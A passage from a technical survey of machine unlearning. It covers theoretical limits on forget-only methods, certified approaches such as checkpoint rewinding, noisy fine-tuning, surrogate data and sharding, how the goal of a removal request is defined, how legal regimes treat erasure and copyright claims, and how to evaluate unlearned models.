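A learner that receives positive numbers and returns the smallest gives 3 for both {3, 4, 9} and {3, 8, 9}. If someone asks to delete the 3, retraining gives 4 in the first case and 8 in the second. An unlearner that has only the model and the forget set receives the same input both times, the number 3 and the request to delete it, so it must treat the two cases alike. Tossing a coin between 4 and 8 is wrong half the time, and no such unlearner can do better under the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition, because $\delta$ must be at least one half however large $\varepsilon$ is.

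Radić and colleagues prove a general version of this for forget-only unlearning, in which the unlearner has only the trained model and the forget set. Suppose several datasets produce the same model and contain the same forget set, but produce well-separated models once that set is removed. Theorem 3.1 then gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, which rises with the number of such datasets and with how faithfully the unlearner preserves a model when there is nothing to delete. Faithfulness matters because an unlearner that always returned the same random model would have perfectly matching outputs but be useless. A weaker bound holds when the datasets produce nearly the same model.

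The theorem uses Rényi divergence to measure closeness, which averages a power of the ratio between two probabilities instead of capping the ratio everywhere. If the divergence has order 2 and the unlearner, when given nothing to delete, moves a model by more than 1.9 in at most 1% of runs, the theorem requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least 3.2 for the two datasets above. At that level, an outcome that occurs in 1% of retraining runs could occur in half of unlearning runs.

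For support-vector machines, the minimum has no upper limit. These classifiers choose the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, so only the examples nearest the boundary affect the result. Suppose two datasets share a positive example at $(\rho,0)$, which is the forget set. In the first, the other examples are at $(\rho,\rho)$, labelled positive, and $(-\rho,-\rho)$, labelled negative. In the second, they are at $(\rho,-\rho)$, labelled positive, and $(-\rho,\rho)$, labelled negative. Both datasets give the weights $(1/\rho,0)$. After the deletion, retraining gives $(1/2\rho,1/2\rho)$ for the first and $(1/2\rho,-1/2\rho)$ for the second, a distance of $1/\rho$. With $\rho=0.01$ the two are 100 apart, and a smaller $\rho$ separates them further. Radić and colleagues conclude that no forget-only unlearner that keeps the model useful can guarantee one finite $\varepsilon$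 for every dataset and request, even if each request deletes a single example. The distance is unlimited only when the learner reports the length of the weight vector. If it reports only the direction, the two retrained results are at right angles, so the distance between them is large but bounded.

A model can avoid the problem by storing more. The learner of smallest numbers could keep its $m+1$ smallest values and then honour any request to delete up to $m$ of them. Radić and colleagues prove that some such storage is unavoidable. If the learner draws $n$ examples from $N$ possible positions, with $n$ at least $2m$, they construct a distribution of datasets for which the ordinary model carries $\log(N/n)$ bits of information about its data, while supporting deletions of up to $m$ examples takes on the order of $m\log(N/n)$ bits. With 1,000 examples, 1,024,000 positions and deletions of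 up to 100, the ordinary model carries 10 bits, while supporting deletions takes about 1,000 if the unlearner must recover the retrained result without error.

Ridge regression, the learner in the proof about training order, has the same weakness. Suppose it fits one coefficient per category to labels of $+1$ and $-1$, with a penalty of 1. A category with one label of each kind gets the coefficient 0, and so does a category with two of each. Retraining without one of the positive labels gives $-1/2$ in the first category and $-1/4$ in the second, so the original coefficient alone isn't enough to determine the correct one after deletion.

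These are worst cases for particular learners. If the request is to delete the 9 from {3, 4, 9}, the right answer is still 3 and the model is enough to produce it. Radić and colleagues extend the result to any learner that minimises training errors over a class of rules, if a limited number of labelled examples can single out each rule. But the forget set in that proof repeats misleading examples until they outweigh all the retained ones, and few real requests would resemble that. Radić and colleagues have not worked out the bound for large neural networks, which memorise much more than a boundary point, and they leave open whether an unlearner could use what such networks memorise. Someone with only the weights and a forget set may therefore reach the retrained model in a given case, but cannot guarantee this in general without another item from the inventory.

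### Rewinding to a checkpoint

The methods below all use more than gradients on the forget set, and Yu and colleagues exclude such methods from their result about training order. All but one of the methods below are certified, meaning they have a proved bound on how far their result can differ from a retrained model.

Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, start from a checkpoint saved $K$ steps before the end of a training run of $T$ steps. They take $K$ new steps on the retained data alone and add random noise to the final weights. Because the checkpoint was already trained on the forget set, the noise is needed to hide any remaining difference from a model trained only on the retained data.

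Their proof allows a loss with many low points, as neural networks have. It does require that the developer trained by plain gradient descent, computing every step on the whole dataset with a small step size $\eta$. It also requires two constants: $L$, a limit on how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, and $G$, a limit on the gradient's size. To remove $m$ of $n$ examples, the noise on each weight needs a standard deviation of

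$$\sigma=\frac{2mG\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{Ln\varepsilon}\,h(K),\qquad h(K)\approx(1+\eta L)^T-(1+\eta L)^K,$$

where the approximation holds for a small forget set. At $K=T$ the noise vanishes and the method is simply retraining. Short of that, rewinding can achieve very little. If $\eta L$ is 0.01 and training took 1,000 steps, going back halfway lowers the required noise by less than 1 per cent, and going back 90 per cent of the way lowers it by 37 per cent.

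If nobody saved a checkpoint, Mu and Klabjan show how to compute one by undoing the last training steps one at a time, much as a single ascent step reversed stage A in the two-point example. But the method requires the full training data, including the forget set, and the original step size, so it can't be used if those records are lost.

The tests removed 1 to 2 per cent of the data, all of it from particular people, and measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For a model that predicts long hospital stays, AUC on test data stayed at about 0.73. For a model that classifies celebrity faces by gender, it fell from 0.984 to 0.948 after a rewind of 7 to 10 per cent and to 0.953 after a rewind of 74 per cent, while a model retrained without noise scored 0.984. These runs used a fixed noise level of 0.01 instead of one calculated from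 a chosen $\varepsilon$, so the scores do not show how much any particular guarantee would reduce AUC. They also used large batches, where the proof requires the whole dataset. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* also notes that the proof covers only full-batch training, though its tests did not contradict the guarantee.

### Noisy fine-tuning on retained data

Someone with all the retained data and enough computing power can train a new model by any procedure, however the old one was trained. The new model may lack some of the old one's abilities. Noisy fine-tuning aims for similar assurance that the removed data no longer influences the model, with less computation.

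Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, place no restriction on how the developer trained the original model, which makes their method the most relevant one for a lost history. First they shrink the weights, if necessary, to a length of at most $C_0$. Then they repeat the step

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\big(\mathrm{clip}_{C_1}(g_t)+\lambda\theta_t\big)+\xi_t .$$

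Here $g_t$ is the gradient on retained data, shortened to $C_1$ if it is longer, $\lambda\theta_t$ pulls the weights towards zero, and $\xi_t$ is fresh random noise. After the initial shrinking, any two starting models are at most $2C_0$ apart. The limit on the gradients stops the updates from driving them far apart again, and the noise masks the remaining difference. After enough steps, an observer can hardly tell which model the process started from, so it makes little difference whether that model had seen the forget set.

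This guarantee compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps. A badly damaged model can satisfy the guarantee, because the retrained model may be just as damaged. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, stress that the certificate covers indistinguishability, not usefulness.

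In one run by Koloskova and colleagues, on a network of 20,000 weights that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the noise added at each step had a typical length of about 35, while the starting weights had a length of at most 20. Accuracy dropped to almost zero within 30 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning then overtook retraining after about one pass through the data, which they take as a sign that useful information had survived. The printed settings make that doubtful, because the pull towards zero halves the weights at every step, and 30 halvings leave less than a billionth of the original. The early lead may come more from the kind of random starting point that the noise produced.

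The method needed somewhat fewer passes through the data than retraining. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it took 10 passes instead of 18 to reach 40 per cent accuracy, and 23 instead of 30 to reach 50 per cent. With a larger network pretrained on public images, where only the last layers had to unlearn, it took 32 passes instead of 34 to reach 60 per cent on a harder 100-class task.

Dolgova and Stich tried the method on a small vision transformer, and accuracy fell from 88 per cent to below 20 and did not recover in 300 further steps of fine-tuning. They also argue that a method whose guarantee holds for every possible starting model, including one with random weights, cannot both reach good accuracy and be much faster than the fastest retraining. If a fixed number of noisy steps turned the trained model into a good one, the same number would have to turn a random model into one nearly as good,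 which would be a faster way to train from scratch. The argument assumes that retraining to a slightly lower standard takes about as long, which seems reasonable, though they list it as a limitation.

Their remedy adds noise to one block of weights at a time and replaces the worst-case distance between starting models with an estimate of the actual distance between the original model and its retrained counterpart. After removing one of the ten image classes, their model scored 83.4 per cent on test data, against 86.1 for retraining, and the process took under a minute, where retraining took 46. But they estimated the distance from ten pairs of training runs, using the same initial weights, data order and settings within each pair, which is possible only for someone who already has the training history. The estimate may be worth computing if it serves many similar requests, but it doesn't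 help with a model of unknown origin.

A sample of the retained data may be enough for the original certificate. The proof by Koloskova and colleagues relies on the clipping and the noise, not on how much data the gradients come from, so it should still hold for a sample chosen without reference to the forget set. Accuracy would probably suffer, since fine-tuning has to rebuild the model from that sample. Model size is a harder obstacle because, at a fixed noise level per weight, the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. Koloskova and colleagues name this as a limit on scaling. All of these experiments used models far smaller than a language model with billions of weights.

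### Surrogate data when the originals are gone

Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, consider an organisation that has deleted its training data but has other data like them. The method makes one large correction to the weights, called a Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss to estimate where retraining would have ended. Let $H_s$ be the curvature measured on the surrogate data and $H_u$ the curvature on the forget set. The estimate for the lost retained data is

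$$\widehat H_r=\frac{nH_s-mH_u}{n-m}.$$

The correction also needs the gradient on the retained data. At the exact minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so the gradient on the retained data can be calculated from the gradient on the forget set. Noise is then added to the weights to mask the possible error. For an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a $\delta$ of one in 100,000, the standard deviation of the noise on each weight is about 4.8 times the proved limit on that error. The limit grows as the surrogate data become less like the original data.

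The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it has a single lowest point and curves definitely upward on every side, and that training reached that point. As described earlier, training order does not matter under these conditions. Language models do not meet these conditions, so the guarantee does not cover them.

Even for a suitable model, unlearning with surrogate data requires knowing how far those data differ from the missing training data. Basaran and colleagues estimate the difference by training a second model on the surrogate data, comparing its predictions with the original model's, and using the original model to generate examples that resemble its training inputs. They acknowledge that the resulting guarantee may be weaker than the one they proved. They also tuned the constants in the proof for each experiment instead of deriving them.

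In their tests of simple classifiers on features from a pretrained image network, test accuracy was at most 1.5 percentage points below that of retraining across three image datasets. But they made each surrogate by splitting a single dataset in two, with the classes in different proportions. Public data gathered years later to stand in for a lost collection could differ from it in many other ways.

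### Preparing for removal before training

A developer who controls future training can make exact removal possible. SISA, the sharding scheme mentioned above, also divides each shard into slices. As *Machine Unlearning* (2019) explains, the developer adds the slices one after another and saves the weights before each. To delete an example, the developer retrains one sub-model from the last save before the affected slice. The system answers queries by combining the outputs of all the sub-models. Exact removal with SISA requires correct records of which shard and slice each example went into, but it doesn't require noise or any assumption about the shape of the loss.

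Deletions ran 4.63 times faster than retraining on a dataset of shopping records, 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers and 1.36 times faster on the much larger ImageNet, where accuracy fell slightly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion but leaves more models to train and maintain. According to *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024), answering queries with $n$ shards also takes $n$ times as much computation. With ten shards, an average deletion would take about a twentieth of the computation of a full training run, but every answer would take ten times as much computation as before.

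Sharding also saves less retraining when the forget set is spread across many shards. If 50 examples are scattered at random across 20 shards, they fall in about 92 per cent of the shards on average, so removing all 50 means retraining most of the system. A developer who expects requests to remove whole sources can avoid this by keeping each source in one shard.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) adapts separation to a single language model. Some of its neurons serve every source, while others, called sinks, are active only for particular sources. During training, information specific to a source tends to collect in its sinks. Switching them off removes the source without further training or any retained data. In tests, removing one article closely matched retraining, and the model performed as well as an ordinary one on general benchmarks. Unlike the other methods here,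 this one relies on separation that emerges from training, and it has experimental support but no certificate.

### What each inventory still allows

For each set of surviving items, the table gives the strongest criterion someone can check. Anyone who has several sets can use the highest row that applies.

| What you have | Strongest criterion you can still check | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
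| All the data, the stage order, the settings and the computing power for a rerun | Retrain equivalence, measured against a retrained model | Reruns vary by chance, so one may not be enough |
| A checkpoint from before the forget set, with the data and settings of every later stage | Retrain equivalence for the stages after the checkpoint | The checkpoint must not have learned the same content elsewhere |
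| A model trained in shards, with its data and saved states | Exact removal, confirmed by rerunning the affected shards | The developer must have planned for it |
| A later checkpoint and the retained data | A certified bound, by rewinding | Full-batch gradient descent and known limits on the loss |
| The weights and the retained data, but no history | A certified bound relative to a retrained model with the same noise | Severe loss of accuracy, and tests only on small models |
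| The weights, the forget set and similar public data | A certified bound if the loss is strongly convex; otherwise, changes in behaviour on both sets | The distance from the lost data is an estimate |
| The weights and the forget set | Changes from the original model, and how easily the content returns | No general assurance about the retrained model |
| Query access only | Changes in the answers to a fixed set of questions | Needs answers saved before the removal |

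## State what must be removed and for what purpose

People can supply the same kind of forget set and want different results. A hospital that removes one patient's letters from a model wants to keep everything the model learned about medicine from other sources. A safety team that supplies fifty descriptions of how to culture a pathogen wants the model to lose the method, including whatever it learned from descriptions the team never found. Nobody can tell which test would show success until the person requesting the removal has said which result they want and whom it should protect.

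### Removing examples or removing what they represent

Triantafillou and colleagues base this distinction on the difference between training and learning. Training reduces a model's error on a set of examples, while learning reduces its expected error on the whole distribution those examples came from, including cases it never saw. They therefore use "untraining" for example removal, which undoes the effect of having trained on the forget set, and "unlearning" for knowledge removal, which extends to everything of the same kind.

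Both tasks start from the same model and the same forget set, but they have different reference models. Let $D_B$ be the complete set of training examples that show a behaviour or concept $B$, and let the forget set $D_f\subseteq D_B$ contain some representative ones. Their Definition 4.1 of knowledge removal requires

$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),D_f,D)\;\approx\;\mathcal{A}(D\setminus D_B),$$

where $\approx$ stands for a measure of closeness such as the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ standard. For example removal, $D_f$ replaces $D_B$ on the right-hand side. The two tasks coincide when the forget set contains every example of $B$.

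A dataset of shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly, illustrates the difference between removing data and removing a behaviour. The forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three shapes still gets the circles right, because several other circles remain in the training data, but it gets the star wrong, because few other stars are left. If the aim is to remove the behaviour "being a circle or a star", the model should get every circle and star wrong and every other shape right. This example assumes that a model that never saw a circle or a star would misclassify them all, but a language model might work out a missing fact from related ones.

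The more strongly a model memorised an example, the more removing that example should change the model. One measure of memorisation is the probability that a model gives an example its training label if it trained on that example, minus the probability if it did not. For example, if a photograph of a cat was mislabelled as a chair, and models that trained on it answer "chair" 95 per cent of the time while other models do so 1 per cent of the time, the score is 0.94, and removing the photograph should change the answer. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, the score may be close to zero, in which case the right response to a removal request is to leave the model unchanged. Removing the concept of a cat would still require a large change.

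The same holds for a model trained with differential privacy, which limits in advance how much any one example can affect the result. Removing one example then requires no change to the model, but the limit loosens as the forget set grows. For $k$ examples, $\varepsilon$ becomes $k\varepsilon$, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 for one example becomes 10 for a hundred. At 10, the probability of an outcome can differ by a factor of roughly 22,000.

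Suppose a model was trained on 1,000 documents about making a certain toxin, and the developer has found 100 of them. After unlearning, a membership inference test cannot distinguish those 100 from similar documents that the model never saw. That is a success if the aim was to remove the 100 documents, but if the aim was to remove knowledge of the toxin, unlearning may have failed completely, because the model can still explain the process from the other 900. As Triantafillou and colleagues point out, running the test on examples outside the forget set could reveal this. The model might even pass the original test without being changed, if it had memorised none of the 100.

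Suppose instead that the model now fails every question about the toxin. The knowledge removal has succeeded, but this result counts against example removal, because a model retrained on the other 900 documents would answer many of the questions.

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that their distinction is needed even though researchers already speak of "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because it is unclear whether these terms describe an algorithm's input or its result. Running an algorithm on a few documents may change nothing, remove the influence of those documents alone, or remove a whole concept, and "data unlearning" could describe all of these. They also argue that even if each paper states its problem clearly, a shared vocabulary would help researchers compare results and choose suitable methods. That is a good reason for a field to agree on terms, but a clear statement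 of the reference model is enough for a single removal.

Such a statement is also safer than the word "unlearning", which now has opposite technical meanings. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified forget set, with a retrained model as the reference. Triantafillou and colleagues call this task "untraining". Yoon and colleagues would call other interventions suppression, editing, obfuscation or refusal, depending on what they do.

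Researchers disagree about what defines the target. Triantafillou and colleagues use a retrained model as the reference even for knowledge removal. Yoon and colleagues argue that many requests to remove knowledge depend on a policy choice that no dataset can settle. A request to "forget Stephen King" could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations.

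Yoon and colleagues have the stronger case when a model's training history is unknown. Nobody can assemble $D_B$ without the training data, and Triantafillou and colleagues accept that a partial forget set does not determine the behaviour. For example, fifty descriptions of culturing one pathogen could represent that pathogen, all pathogens or ordinary laboratory technique. Definition 4.1 still describes the goal, but someone has to state in words what the behaviour includes and excludes, and other tests have to replace comparison with the missing reference model.

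### Removing data and suppressing outputs

A model that meets a stated reference may still not give the requester what they wanted. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which eliminates the influence of training data on a model's weights, from suppression, which makes unwanted outputs less likely. A developer can suppress outputs by changing the weights or by adding a filter that blocks certain answers. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression because these methods act on the probability of chosen answers and do not generally guarantee a match with a retrained model.

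Suppressing information may leave it in the weights, but removing it does not guarantee that the model will stop producing it. A model retrained without a particular phone number could still produce that number, because it has learned from others what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues also describe CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It was trained on no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it could still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the character appeared in people's personal photographs in the training set.

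Enlarging the forget set can remove too much. A developer might stop a model drawing Spider-Man by removing every image involving comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, or the human form, but the model would lose far more than anyone asked for. Even a narrow removal can change answers to questions that seem unrelated.

Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning alone is unlikely to achieve full compliance with any law. They recommend that judges and regulators define reasonable best efforts for each setting and assess the steps a developer took rather than demand perfect results. They also suggest that suppression is often what the people concerned really want.

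Later work has mostly built on their argument. Yoon and colleagues make a similar distinction but want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removal, and Triantafillou and colleagues refer readers to Bogen and colleagues for the legal questions. The natively unlearnable models described earlier address part of the practical objection, but a model that matches its retrained counterpart could still generate an image of Mickey Mouse.

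The recommendation to rely on suppression also depends on who has the weights. A company that serves a model over the internet can filter every answer. If it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

### A person's request for erasure

An erasure request protects a person from the organisation that used their data and from anyone who might extract those data from the model. If the person objects that the organisation used their data without permission, the relevant standard is a model that was never trained on those data. Bogen and colleagues note that suppressing outputs may not remedy missing consent, and that the model might still legitimately draw conclusions about the person from data that others agreed to share. If the person objects to disclosure, the information needs to be unobtainable from the model, whatever its source. Even a model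 retrained without the person's records could still infer their health from similar people's records and details in a user's question.

In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on grounds such as withdrawn consent, unlawful use or the data no longer being necessary. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims. The article does not mention AI models or retraining, so its effect on a model depends on whether the model contains personal data.

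The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, addressed that question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). Under the opinion, authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract their data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology.

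This test measures what people can obtain from the model and requires no comparison with a retrained one. The Board also says that if a developer trains a model unlawfully and then makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, as long as that operation involves no personal data. An authority could still penalise the original training, but the model would not have to behave as if that training had never happened.

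A model that no longer recites anyone's data can still fail the standard, because developers should also test against attacks such as membership inference. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. The Board also notes that measures acting on a model's outputs may do nothing against direct extraction by someone with access to the model, so a filter would rarely be enough to make a model with published weights anonymous. Removing one person's records cannot make a model anonymous while it still reveals other people's, because the standard covers everyone in the training data.

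A lost training history makes anonymity harder to demonstrate. The Board wants authorities to examine documentation of the data sources and of the measures taken during development. If an authority cannot confirm from this documentation that the developer effectively anonymised the model, it may find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance. A company that deploys someone else's model should also appropriately assess whether the developer trained it lawfully, including by checking where the data came from.

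The opinion mentions unlearning and output filters, but as optional safeguards. A developer that relies on its "legitimate interest" as the legal basis for using personal data must weigh that interest against people's rights, and such safeguards can count in the developer's favour. The Board's examples include letting people report memorised data, so that the developer can assess relevant unlearning techniques, and filtering personal data out of answers. Listing these measures as safeguards does not establish that either one satisfies a request under Article 17.

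In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), France's data protection authority, the CNIL, says people's rights cover both the training dataset and any model that is not anonymous, which generally includes large language models. To handle a request, a developer with the training data can look for the person there first and then check whether the model memorised anything about them. Without the data, the developer can use what it knows about the types of data involved to decide what to ask the model. The person can also supply prompts that they believe reveal their data. The developer must check whether an answer came from the model or from a web search or database attached to it, because removing something from the weights won't remove it from those sources.

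The CNIL names retraining and filters as practical responses, but describes the available solutions as either expensive and delicate or imperfect. A developer's obligations depend on proportionality, which weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could cause against the cost and feasibility of the remedy. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that developers may retrain periodically to handle many requests at once, and must use robust filters or similar measures where retraining is disproportionate. The CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data over lists of blocked names, which would require the developer to keep the names of people who asked to be forgotten.

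The CNIL's guidance allows filters as an adequate response in some cases, but a filter chosen because retraining costs too much does not show that the model has unlearned anything. The CNIL recommends telling people how the developer handled their request, particularly when the developer has changed the dataset but not the model. It also says that a developer that cannot identify people in its training data need not keep those data just to answer future requests, even if keeping them would make retraining possible. A developer can therefore follow the guidance and still be unable to produce the reference model.

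Two drafts the EDPB published in July 2026 leave this approach in place. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) list measures against memorisation and regurgitation among the safeguards developers can adopt. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) reads the draft as acknowledging that developers cannot easily make a model unlearn, but objects that the draft's requirements do not always reflect this.

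The other draft concerns anonymisation in general. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset could be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. If authorities apply that reasoning to models, a model might count as anonymous for a customer who can only send it questions but not for the company that holds the weights. Anyone claiming removal would then have to specify which party the claim covers.

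Even with ordinary records, national authorities found that some organisations had answered erasure requests with ineffective anonymisation instead of deletion, according to the EDPB report quoted in IAPP's *EDPB releases reports on CEF, anonymization stakeholder workshop*.

California also ties the question to what a model can reveal. Since January 2025, its Consumer Privacy Act has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The act gives a business 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90. That would be a tight schedule for retraining a large model, but the deletion right does not specify a retrained model as the standard. The right covers information that the business collected from the consumer, so it is a poor fit for text scraped from other people's websites.

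### Orders to delete a whole model

Regulators sometimes demand the deletion of an entire model, which Bogen and colleagues call algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photographs. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had improperly collected from children.

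These orders protect people from a company that gained by misusing their data, and they take that gain away. The company should not keep a product it could have built only by breaking the rules. Neither order let the company keep its model by showing that it resembled a retrained one or that a filter blocked its outputs. Deleting a model removes everything in it, so no unlearning test is necessary. The company must still identify which models came from the data, and it may be unable to do so without reliable records.

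The EDPB treats deletion as a last step. An authority that finds unlawful training can impose a fine, restrict the use of the data or order the deletion of part of the dataset. Where partial deletion is impossible, it can order the deletion of the whole dataset, the model or both, if proportionate. In deciding, it may consider whether the developer could repair the breach, for example by retraining. Under this approach, retraining is one possible remedy, and an authority does not have to judge the others against it.

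### A rightsholder's claim

A copyright claim protects an author or publisher from the developer that copied their work, and from users who could get a substitute for it from the model. Changing the model later does not undo the copying, which is judged by what the developer did and whether the law allowed it. To prevent substitution, the model must stop producing the protected expression, even if it could have learned that expression from someone else's copy.

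According to Bogen and colleagues, a defendant would be wrong to conclude that the plaintiff's novel did not cause an output just because a model retrained without the novel produces the same passage. Other copies, quotations and derivative works may remain in the training data, and it is very hard to establish that a model trained without all of them. A difference between the two models is also weak evidence, because even two training runs on the same data can differ noticeably.

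Suppressing infringing outputs is also difficult, because US courts ask whether an output is "substantially similar" to the protected expression, and no formula captures that judgment across different works. Copyright permits some copying, such as parody, so a filter strict enough to stop every infringing Spider-Man would block some lawful ones. The filter would also need to recognise Spider-Man, so the complete system would still contain that knowledge even if the model did not.

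Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights can be a copy of a work. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI* that language models able to reproduce memorised song lyrics contained copies of them, and it granted an injunction. In the same month the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy of photographs that it did not store. Both were first-instance rulings, under different laws and about different kinds of model. Under the Munich court's reasoning, filtering a model's outputs could leave an infringing copy in the weights, so memorised text must be removed from the model itself. A model that stores none of the works contains no copy to remove under the London court's reasoning. Neither court used similarity to a retrained model as its test.

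In *Bartz v Anthropic*, the largest settlement of 2025, the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but it did not have to remove anything from its models. Destroying the files prevents their use in future training, but it also eliminates material needed to build an exact reference model later.

Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy, quoted in *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026), similarly warns musicians about licensing deals, saying that a promise to leave works out of future training does not prove that an existing model has forgotten them. A rightsholder negotiating a removal should therefore specify whether it covers stored files, future training, current weights or outputs.

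Some claims do depend on the counterfactual. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer that trained a model on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. After unlearning, the model no longer answers those problems, but it still solves many other hard ones. If the owner objects to the skill the developer gained from the solutions, blocking the original answers does almost nothing to address that objection. The model should be only as skilled as one trained without the solutions, and checking this requires a reference model or a good substitute for one.

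### Knowledge that helps to cause serious harm

When the target is knowledge of how to make a weapon, the threat is a user, and the people to protect are potential victims who may have no connection to the training data. Unlearning succeeds if a determined user can't get the help they need from the model. Whether the model matches one retrained without the targeted documents is almost irrelevant. If a model retrained without every document on a toxin could still derive the recipe from general chemistry, matching it would not protect anyone.

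Removing the obvious documents may still be worthwhile. Bogen and colleagues cite the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example of data with a high potential for harm. But much dangerous knowledge is a combination of harmless facts. A high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and removing all chemistry would ruin the model for students.

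Users can also supply the missing information themselves. Someone who already has a recipe can paste it into a question and ask the model to explain a difficult step, so the model may help even if unlearning has completely removed that text from it. Or they may need only one innocuous detail about a chemical reaction to complete what they know. Unlearning controls what a model contains or tends to produce, but not what people do with its answers.

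Evaluators often measure this kind of removal with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer-security hazards. Yoon and colleagues point out that a lower score shows worse performance on those subjects, not that a defined part of the training data was deleted. Worse performance is the right kind of evidence for this purpose, but multiple-choice questions do not show whether a model can help someone who brings their own documents.

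Anyone who requests such a removal must therefore specify what help the model should no longer give, to whom, and what access those people have to the model. Yoon and colleagues give the example of bomb-making, where the target could be only the step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. Removing the chemistry as well leaves a skilled user less to work with, but it also stops the model from helping everyone else with ordinary chemistry.

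## Compare behaviour on the forget set and on what should remain

Once testers have stated what the removal should achieve, they can check it by asking the model questions. An unlearned model meets the criterion of behavioural indistinguishability if nobody could tell it from a reference model by their answers. The criterion covers questions about the forget set, where the answers should change, and questions about everything else, where most answers should stay the same. Without a retrained model, testers need a different substitute for each kind of question.

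### What to compare with

The natural reference for retained abilities is the model before unlearning, because it shares the unlearned model's whole training history, even if nobody knows that history. But it also carries the influence of the forget set. If the forget set taught the model a general skill, as the unauthorised mathematics solutions did in the earlier example, a score on that skill that matches the original model's is a sign that the influence remains. Yoon and colleagues draw this conclusion from the definition of unlearning. The original model is therefore a fair reference only for abilities that owe little to the forget set, and the tester has to justify treating an ability as one of these.

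The choice of retained questions also affects how much damage a test finds. When Maini and colleagues removed 5 per cent of TOFU's invented authors with a method that also trains on retained data, scores on the other invented authors dropped sharply, scores on real authors dropped less, and general knowledge hardly changed. A test of general knowledge alone would have missed most of the damage. Averages can also hide damage. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied four methods to a classifier of small photographs. Accuracy on the retained photographs stayed above 94 per cent for all four, but on the retained photographs that such models memorise most strongly, it averaged 65 per cent, against 96 per cent for a retrained model.

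On the forget set, the original model serves only as a control. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) recommends including it because one record often has so little influence that the original model's predictions are already close to those of a retrained model. If the original model passes a test, the unlearned model passing it too is not evidence that the unlearning had any effect.

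The easiest reference to obtain for the forget set is a group of similar examples that the model never saw. A hospital could compare the letters it removed with letters from the same clinic and year that never entered the training data. This assumes that a model trained on neither group would perform equally well on both. The assumption is reasonable if the forget set was chosen at random, but real requests come from particular people about particular documents, so the two groups may differ in difficulty.

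Polat and colleagues show how misleading this comparison can be. They built artificial datasets from families of closely related records, deleted one record, retrained a simple regression model and measured its error on the deleted record. They call the expected value of this error the deletion floor. The median error was 0.33 times the model's usual test error when the deleted record had no relatives, and 0.04 times when a single relative remained in the training data. A removed record with surviving relatives should therefore stay easy to predict, and a perfect removal would look like a failure if that record were compared with unseen records that have no relatives.

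Another possible reference is a different model that was never trained on the forget set, such as one published before the documents existed. This assumes that exposure to the forget set is the only difference that matters, although the two models probably also differ in size, data and tuning. Some measures are comparable across models. Maini and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and the much smaller Phi-1.5 on the same invented authors, and the two models' results on those authors were indistinguishable under TOFU's statistical test. But both models had learned the answers. On questions that neither was trained on, two models' guesses may differ considerably, and an older model may lack related facts from which the unlearned one could infer an answer.

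A tester can also approximate full retraining by training two small models, one with the forget set and one without it, and measuring the difference between them. This assumes that the difference would be similar in the full model. Larger models generally memorise more, so the small models will probably understate how much the answers should change. If the original data are missing, the tester also has to use substitute data and guess the order of the training stages, and the order alone can change the outcome of local unlearning.

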